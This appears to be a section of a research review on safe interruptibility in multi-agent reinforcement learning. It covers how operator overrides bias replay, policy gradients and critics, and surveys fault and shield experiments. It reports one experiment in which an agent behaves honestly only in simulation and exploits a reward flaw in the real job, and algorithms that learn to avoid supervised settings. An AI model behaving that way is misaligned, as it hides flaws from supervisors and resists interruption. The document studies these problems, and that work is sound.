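Experience replay has a further problem when several agents learn at once. The buffer contains steps recorded when the other agents had different policies and, if operators interrupt them, when θ was lower. Suppose agent a in the matching game is an independent learner, and b prefers action 0 but an operator forces it to play 1 with probability θ. If half of a's buffer dates from when θ was 0.3 and half from when it was 0.9, a's estimate for action 0 is the average of 0.665 and 0.095, or 0.38. This estimate matches neither the value under b's current behaviour nor the 0.95 that a should learn.

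Pruning removes the effect of θ from this average, but b's old policies still affect it. If b's preference switched from 1 to 0 halfway through the pruned buffer, a's estimate would be 0.5. Pruning also makes the experiences in the buffer older. If an operator tries to interrupt two agents at every step and θ is 0.9, filling a buffer with 10,000 uninterrupted steps takes about a million steps.

Experience replay works better for a joint-action learner that uses Q-learning, because old steps record every agent's action and the rewards are still correct for those actions.

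Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested two remedies for outdated replay data in independent learners, without interruptions. Importance weighting multiplies the effect of each stored step by the probability that the other agents' current policies would choose the recorded actions, divided by the probability under their policies at the time. Obsolete steps usually get small weights. The other remedy gives the network a "fingerprint" of when each step took place, consisting of the training iteration and the exploration rate, so that it can learn different values for different stages of training.

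They tested both methods on combat in the computer game StarCraft, with three or five units on each side. A separate learner controlled each unit and saw only part of the map. Ordinary replay did better than no replay in every case, despite the outdated data. For networks without memory, fingerprints improved results considerably, while importance weighting helped only slightly. As exploration declined, most weights became very small, so few stored steps had much influence on learning. Combining the two methods gave no further benefit.

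Networks with a memory gained less from either method, and nothing in the three-unit battles. They could already infer the stage of training from what they had seen, such as other units' apparently random moves. Foerster and colleagues could estimate the exploration rate fairly accurately from the network's memory alone. A network with a memory might likewise learn to recognise periods when an operator is overriding other agents, if it can see those agents' actions.

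Importance weighting could also correct for interruptions. In the matching game with θ = 0.9, b's base policy plays 0 with probability 0.95, but b actually plays it in 9.5% of steps. Agent a would weight the steps where b plays 0 by 0.95/0.095 = 10 and the others by 0.05/0.905 ≈ 0.06, and would recover the correct estimate of 0.95. Agent b would only have to send this weight instead of a flag. The effective sample size of 1,000 steps would then be about 105, only slightly more than the 100 steps that pruning keeps. If the operator instead forced the action b already prefers, it would be about 710.

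The idea behind fingerprints could also be applied to interruptions, which Foerster and colleagues did not test. The network could receive the interruption flag with each step and learn different values for interrupted and uninterrupted steps. The agent would then use the uninterrupted values to choose its actions. In a table, this is the same as pruning. A network could still use the interrupted steps to learn what the two cases have in common, though the two sets of values might interfere with each other.

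*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls replay more dangerous with several agents than with one, and still recommends storing a fingerprint with each step, such as the policy version, training iteration or exploration rate. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) instead prioritizes replaying steps that help an agent adapt when its environment changes. This improved performance by 11.54% over the best existing replay methods on four simulated control tasks. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points to schemes that adapt quickly when a teammate's policy suddenly changes.

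These methods seem poorly suited to interruptions, because they are meant to help an agent keep up with changes. When an operator starts to override b, a should not adapt. A method that detects changes in b's behaviour faster would also make a learn the interruptions faster, unless it could tell them apart from changes in b's own policy.

### On-policy learning

The reviewer who asked about neural networks also said that El Mhamdi and colleagues' analysis does not apply to on-policy methods, which "seems like a major omission". This criticism is broadly fair, though the analysis does allow Safe Sarsa.

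Langlois and Everitt show that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't determine how it responds to interference. They compare ordinary Sarsa with a version that, like Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy. Both are on-policy, but ordinary Sarsa takes later modifications of its actions into account, while the other version, like Q-learning, learns to act as though nobody modified them.

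They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and moves towards those that earn more. In their task, the agent chooses between a simulated job and a real one. In either, it can do the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. If its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation, a supervisor aborts the real job, and the agent receives −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs:

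- Q-learning and the modified Sarsa chose the real job and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept stopping them.
- Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulated job, where nobody intervenes.
- The evolution strategy behaved honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real job.

The evolution strategy earned the most reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and the modified Sarsa arguably preferable, because the behaviour of these two algorithms makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

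### How forced actions enter a policy gradient

Langlois and Everitt's experiments don't include policy-gradient methods, which are now very common. These methods move the parameters $\phi$ of a policy $\pi_\phi$ in the direction

$$\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. The gradient $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)$ points towards parameters that make the action $a_t$ more likely. Actions that precede a high reward therefore become more likely. Interruptions can distort both factors, since the agent may not have chosen $a_t$, and the later rewards in $G_t$ may result from forced actions.

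A new calculation shows the effect on the choice of action. Suppose a single agent repeatedly chooses between action 0, with a reward of 1, and action 1, with a reward of 0.5. Its policy has one parameter, and increasing it raises the probability of action 0. The policy currently gives each action a probability of 0.5, but an operator forces the agent to play action 1 with probability θ = 0.9. The table gives the average push towards action 0 per step. A negative number means the agent learns to prefer action 1, the worse action.

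| Treatment of forced steps | Average push towards the better action |
|---|---|
| No interruptions | 0.125 |
| Agent treats the forced action as its own choice | −0.213 |
| The same, with the average reward subtracted from each reward | 0.024 |
| Agent records the action it proposed, with the reward for the forced one | 0.0125 |
| Agent leaves forced steps out of the update | 0.0125 |
| Agent learns from forced actions with importance weights | 0.125 |

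If the agent treats forced actions as its own, it reinforces action 1 simply because it takes that action so often and always gets a positive reward. Subtracting the average reward, as many policy-gradient methods do in some form, corrects the direction of the update in this example.

The fourth treatment is common in work on safety filters, which replace dangerous actions automatically. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain that recording the proposed action suits on-policy learning, because the policy then learns only from actions it produced. They consider recording the executed action a better fit for off-policy learning. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) says that on-policy methods must record the proposed action, but warns that the agent may come to depend on the filter. The learning signal is also weak. When a filter switches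 to a fixed fallback, the executed action no longer depends on the policy (*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, 2026). When a filter picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, several unsafe actions may lead to the same safe one, and the gradient then loses information about the differences between them (*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, 2025).

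Research on filters also has a different aim. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, agents performed better when they received a penalty each time the safety check intervened. Such a penalty is useful if the agent should learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself, but penalizing interruptions would strengthen the incentive to avoid them, which Orseau and Armstrong wanted to remove.

Conrad and colleagues use the fifth treatment for their simulated drone, because the reward can't be credited to an action the drone didn't take. Their critic, the network that predicts future reward, still learns from the overrides. This is reasonable for a drone that should expect overrides in use, but it doesn't make an agent safely interruptible.

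Leaving out the forced steps removes the forced actions from the update but not their effect on the value of earlier actions. The warehouse robot decides to go outside before anyone interrupts it, so that decision stays in the update, and the rewards that follow still include those from interrupted trips. As with ordinary Sarsa, the robot learns to stay indoors once θ is high enough.

A policy-gradient update fails the second condition of the 2017 definition because later rewards depend on θ even when the parameters, state and action are given.

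### What importance weighting can and cannot repair

Importance weights can correct the warehouse robot's estimate as well. In the rain, the robot ignores one interruption in ten and carries in a box for a reward of 1. If its base policy never turns back, the completed trips get a weight of 10 and the interrupted ones a weight of 0. The estimated value of a trip in the rain is then 1 on average, the same as in dry weather.

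Importance weights multiply over time and can become very large. If an operator tries to interrupt ten steps in a row, and the base policy would never take the forced actions, the robot gets through all ten uninterrupted with a probability of one in $10^{10}$. That sequence then has a weight of $10^{10}$. Foerster and colleagues note the same problem for policy gradients, where importance ratios become products over many steps. Capping large weights makes the estimates more stable but biases them.

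Weights for the current action also don't correct how often the agent visits each state. For the robot with two rooms, each step needs a weight for the choice of room that led there. When the operator forces the robot right and θ = 0.8, this weight is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the right room and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the left, which returns $w$ to 0.5. If reaching a state depended on ten such choices, the weights would vary so much that the robot would need about 27,000 times as much data for the same precision.

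Reweighting the data can't help if an agent always obeys interruptions, because the actions that the operator prevents never occur in the data. The agent must also know how likely it was to be interrupted. It can't calculate this probability if the operator reacts to something the state doesn't record, such as ice on the road.

For a single learner, it may be more practical to train the critic the way Safe Sarsa trains its values. The policy update would then use the critic's values instead of the rewards that followed. In the warehouse, the critic would value a trip at 1, and the robot would learn to go outside. When the values are stored in tables, Langlois and Everitt's convergence result for the modified Sarsa supports training the critic this way, but it doesn't cover the combined method.

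The reviewer suggested strong entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for staying random. This would help with exploration but wouldn't remove the bias. In the matching game, suppose agent b's base policy is fixed and plays action 0 with probability 0.95, but an operator forces b to play 1 with probability θ = 0.9. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, agent a plays 0 with probability 0.31, compared with 0.71 if nobody interrupts b.

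### Critics that see everyone's actions

A centralised critic uses all the agents' actions during training, while each agent's policy uses only that agent's observations. MADDPG, a multi-agent policy-gradient method, trains agents this way. According to *A Survey on DRL based UAV Communications and Networking* (2025), its replay buffer stores the actions and rewards of all agents for every step.

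Such a critic resembles a joint-action learner. If it used a table and saw the full state, it would inherit the guarantee for joint-action learners under two further conditions. First, it must learn from the executed actions. Suppose it learned from the proposed actions instead, and an operator forced b to play 1 with θ = 0.9. When both agents proposed 0, their actions would match only if b ignored the interruption, so the critic's value for that pair would settle at 0.1 instead of 1. Following the usual advice for on-policy learning, which is to record the proposed action, would therefore break the guarantee.

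The critic's target also must not depend on forced actions in the next step. A joint-action learner that uses Safe Sarsa needs every agent to report the action its base policy would have taken. Centralised training makes this much easier because the training system has access to all the policies and can sample the next actions from them.

When a neural network replaces the table, the critic's values again depend on which states the agents visit, so the guarantee doesn't fully carry over. Seeing every agent's actions doesn't reduce the bias in the two-room example, which has only one agent.

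A critic with correct values also doesn't ensure that the policies ignore interruptions. Suppose it has learned that matching is worth 1 and differing 0. To update a's policy, the training system has to average these values over b's actions. If it takes b's actions from the buffer, including the forced ones, a learns to play 1, as an independent learner would. If it draws them from b's current base policy instead, a keeps playing 0.

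Resampling the actions needs no interruption flag, discards no data and avoids learning from actions from outdated policies in the replay buffer. But it requires access to every agent's policy while the agents learn. That is realistic when one developer trains all the agents together in simulation, but not for cars from different manufacturers that keep learning on the road.

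## Experiments on teams in which one member is stopped, overridden or fails

El Mhamdi and colleagues support their definition with proofs and worked examples but no experiments. One reviewer wrote that the paper did not illustrate its practical implications (NIPS, 2017). No one appears to have directly tested dynamic safe interruptibility or pruning since, although a thesis or less visible paper that cites the 2017 work may contain such a test. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, Q-learning ignored interference with its actions, as theory predicts, but each experiment had only one learner.

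A direct test of the 2017 theorems would train a team with interruptions, end the interruptions, and compare the team with one that was never interrupted. The closest experiments had other purposes, mainly helping teams cope with faults or follow safety rules. How much evidence they provide about the theorems depends on whether the other agents could tell that a member was disturbed, whether the team learned from the disturbed steps, and how it performed once the disturbances ended.

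### Drones that drop out for good

Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained simulated drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. A team had one to eight drones and up to 36 sensors to visit. All drones received the same reward of 10 for each new sensor and the same small penalty for every step without one.

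After each step, every drone had a fixed chance of failing permanently, though the last one always survived. The researchers trained one policy with no failures, one with a 0.05% chance and one with a 0.2% chance. They then tested each policy at all three rates, so some tests show how a team that trained with failures performs when the failures stop:

| Chance of failure per drone and step in training | Missions completed in tests without failures | Mean time in tests without failures |
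|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 31.2 s |
| 0.05% | 99.1% | 36.2 s |
| 0.2% | 99.6% | 32.9 s |

Frequent failures in training did almost no lasting harm. The middle row's policy was five seconds slower than the first row's, but about half of that gap comes from its few extra unfinished missions, each of which counts as 500 seconds. The rest may be chance, since the researchers trained each policy only once and it would be odd for rare failures to do more damage than frequent ones.

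When a drone was lost, it immediately disappeared from the other drones' observations, and the survivors went on learning as a smaller team. The loss was therefore part of the state, and a Q-table would have separate values for teams of four and five. Theorem 3 concerns a different situation, in which a learner sees the same state whether or not an operator is overriding its partner, and only the rewards differ.

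Even so, the failure rate affected the values the drones learned. The shared critic's target for a surviving drone includes the team's future reward, but its target for a drone that has just failed includes only the last reward. The critic averages over these targets, so a failure chance of 0.2% has roughly the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by 0.998. A reward 100 steps ahead then counts for about 18% less. A rule that handled interruptions this way would violate the second condition of the 2017 definition. In this task, the extra discounting seems to have made little difference.

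Lamenza and colleagues also compared two policies trained without failures, one with teams of varying size and one always with five drones. They tested both on teams that started with five drones, and raised the failure rate. The success rate of the policy trained only with five drones fell sharply, while the other policy still completed most missions.

This suggests a drawback of pruning that the 2017 paper doesn't discuss. Agents that discard every step in which any agent was interrupted don't learn how to act while a teammate is interrupted. If interruptions are common after deployment, such a team may do as badly as the drones that had only flown in groups of five. The comparison is loose because an interrupted agent is still present and usually regains control.

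### Teammates that malfunction during training

In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the faulty agent stays in the team but another policy chooses its actions, which is much closer to an interruption than removing the agent would be. During training, a program called the Switcher decides at each step whether to override an agent, and which one. A second program then picks that agent's action, either at random or to do as much damage as possible. The Switcher receives a fixed penalty for each override, so it learns to intervene only where a fault does the most damage. In a simulated road network, it intervened mostly at intersections and at the points where cars enter or leave.

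The method, MARTA, works on top of existing algorithms. Two of them are QMIX and VDN, which learn Q-values for each agent's own actions and combine them into a value for the whole team; VDN simply adds them up. The researchers compared each algorithm with and without MARTA in four environments with three to eight agents. They ran each setting three times, and the scores come from tests in which agents still malfunctioned. A higher score is better:

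| Environment | Base algorithm | Score without MARTA | Score with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic junction | QMIX | −54.2 | −48.2 |
| Traffic junction | VDN | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Foraging | QMIX | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Foraging | VDN | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| StarCraft, 3 units | VDN | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, 8 units | VDN | 5.08 | 5.58 |

The gain of 117% in the three-unit battles is the largest that Mguni and colleagues report. They explain that a single failure matters more in a small team. The gain is uncertain, though, because the standard deviation of the lower score across the three runs was 3.14, more than the score itself.

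The team learns from the overridden steps, which the training system stores along with the action actually carried out. The paper describes no signal to tell the other agents about a fault. During use, the agents act on their own observations, so they can respond to a fault only if they notice its effects.

MARTA's goal is almost the opposite of the 2017 paper's. Its agents are meant to adapt to the overrides, and Mguni and colleagues prove that a tabular version converges to the best policy for a world in which the faults continue. The fixed point therefore depends on the faults, which the second condition of dynamic safe interruptibility rules out.

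An invented example based on the foraging game shows how learning from faults could lower a team's reward once the faults stop. Suppose two agents can lift an item worth 1, and a third can either help them or collect something worth 0.2 alone. In 40% of steps, one of the three, chosen at random, malfunctions and contributes nothing. If the third agent works alone, the team earns about 0.91 per step, because a malfunction often ruins the lift. If all three stand by the item, the team always earns 1, so a team that learns from the faults keeps the third agent there as a backup. Without faults, however, the team would earn 1.2 if the third agent worked alone, so keeping the backup would reduce its reward by a sixth. A team that pruned the faulty steps would learn to have the third agent work alone, and would earn less while the faults lasted.

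Mguni and colleagues recognise this kind of trade-off, writing that if the Switcher faces almost no penalty for overrides, it can use them everywhere, and the team may become too cautious. But the scores above don't show how much reward a team gives up after the faults end.

The experiments also use algorithms that fall between the two kinds of learner in the 2017 paper. VDN trains on every agent's executed actions, but Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it because VDN has no separate value for each joint action. In the matching game, the sum of two separate values can't represent a reward for matching, so the best fit ranks agent a's actions by their average rewards, as independent Q-learning does. If an operator usually forced agent b to play 1, agent a would switch to action 1 even though the training data recorded b's actions.

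### Safety filters that override actions

A safety filter, also called a shield, replaces actions that seem unsafe. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a team can have one central shield for joint actions or a separate shield for each agent, but a shielded agent may become too conservative because it never experiences some situations. The survey suggests combining shields with other safety methods early in training and gradually lifting the shields.

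Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to the situation in Theorem 3. They place shields on some independent learners, including Q-learners, and leave others unshielded. Their shields don't block actions outright but make unsafe ones less likely:

$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{safe}\mid s)}\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

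Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, $\pi^+$ the shielded one, and $P(\text{safe}\mid s)$ the average safety of the actions $\pi$ would choose. The shield can also act like an operator whom the agent always obeys, forcing a single action by rating all others completely unsafe.

One of their games is the stag hunt. Two players who both hunt a stag each receive a large reward, a player who hunts it alone receives a penalty, and a player who hunts a hare receives a small reward whatever the other does. Suppose these rewards are 5, −5 and 1 (invented numbers). If a partner hunts the stag half the time, the other player's average reward for hunting it is 0, so that player prefers the hare. Now suppose the partner has a shield that rates the stag as 90% safe and the hare as 30% safe. The partner then hunts the stag with probability 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75. The other player's average reward for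 hunting the stag rises to 2.5, so that player switches to the stag despite having no shield.

Chatterji and Acar report that shielding only some of the agents can make the whole group considerably safer, and they present shields as a way to select a good equilibrium. The unshielded agents learn from their own observations and rewards and get no separate signal when a shield intervenes. The safety result supports the premise of Theorem 3, that overriding one independent learner changes what another one learns. Chatterji and Acar averaged their results over five runs of each experiment.

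Chatterji and Acar want the effect that El Mhamdi and colleagues want to prevent, and whether it is harmful depends on the game. In the stag hunt, the partner would also learn to prefer the stag, so the pair might keep hunting it after the shield is gone. If someone removed the shield before the partner had learned this, the other player would earn 0 instead of 1. Chatterji and Acar's definition of safe learning requires agents to follow the rules both in training and in use, so they don't aim to remove the shield.

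In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) apply a filter to cars that learn to drive in roundabouts and at intersections. The filter predicts what would happen if every car braked to a stop along its route, and adjusts a car's controls as little as possible to keep this emergency stop safe. In tests on recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human drivers, the filtered policies shortened the median travel time by 14% without any collisions.

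Each car broadcasts its route and parts of its state, including position and speed. The filter doesn't need information about whether another car's filter has just intervened, so the broadcast isn't an interruption flag. But Xu and colleagues assume that all cars cooperate and exchange data reliably and without delay, which is at least as demanding as the assumption behind pruning.

They also keep the filter on while the cars continue learning on unfamiliar maps, so the cars learn from filtered driving. The aim is to make the policy itself safer, so that the filter intervenes less often. They note that a filter alone doesn't change the policy, which keeps proposing unsafe actions. The 2017 definition allows this, since an agent that learned to avoid being overridden would have learned from the interruptions.

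Another experiment suggests that training under a shield may matter less than having one during use. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the groups of agents that reached the most targets without colliding included one that had trained under a shield and one that received the same shield only for evaluation. Testing agents that train under a shield and then lose it would be more informative about interruptibility.

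Shields for separate agents also depend on information about the others. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields in six cooperative environments. In three of them, the chosen safety rule could not be split into separate shields, because each agent's shield had to allow for whatever the others might do. Where ordinary separate shields were possible, a method based on contracts between the agents earned more reward than those shields and approached the reward of a centrally controlled team.

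The main studies compare as follows.

| Study | What happens to the team member | Do the others receive a signal? | Does the team learn from the affected steps? | Performance once it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamenza and colleagues | Fails permanently | Yes, it disappears from view | Yes | 99.1–99.6% of missions completed |
| Mguni and colleagues | Another policy picks its actions | None described | Yes | Main scores include faults |
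| Chatterji and Acar | A shield changes its action probabilities | No separate signal | Yes | Shields are meant to stay on |
| Xu and colleagues | A filter adjusts its controls | State and route, but no flag | Yes, when learning on new maps | Traffic result has the filter on |

None of the four prunes the affected steps, so they provide no evidence on Theorem 4. They also use neural networks for most or all of their experiments, while the theorems require tables. A careful test of pruning in one of these environments could therefore fail without contradicting the 2017 proofs.

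### Interventions between language models

*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) studies language-model agents that solve problems together while another agent intervenes in their discussion. It cites Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptibility, but here an "interruption" is a suggestion, and the collaborators must judge whether it helps or hinders their shared understanding. The training method discourages collaborators from relying too closely on these suggestions by comparing their behaviour with a counterfactual policy. Nobody takes over a collaborator's actions, so there are no forced steps to flag or prune, whereas the 2017 theorems concern actions that an agent did not choose.

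### Training in simulation first

In EPFL's 2017 article, El Mhamdi says that reinforcement learning works really well when mistakes have minor consequences. For safety reasons, he would not use it to run the self-driving shuttle buses in the Swiss town of Sion without human supervision. Instead, he would train the system in a simulation, like those he says Tesla uses, and then install it in a car that explores little.

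Pruning is easier in a simulation, because one program controls all the buses and can record exactly when each interruption happens. Flags can't go missing, and discarding steps wastes only computing time. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, so the designers could leave interruptions out. But then the buses would get no practice driving near a bus whose passenger has taken over, much like the drones that had trained only in teams of five.

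A low exploration rate also adds up across a fleet. If each of ten buses acts at random in 1% of steps, at least one does so in almost 10% of steps. If the buses stopped learning once they were on the road, interruptions there couldn't bias them, but they also couldn't adapt to anything the simulation had got wrong. Xu and colleagues point out that learned driving policies get worse on unfamiliar roads and when they move from simulation to real vehicles. Their answer is to continue training on new maps. If the buses did this on real roads, passengers' interruptions would enter the training data again.
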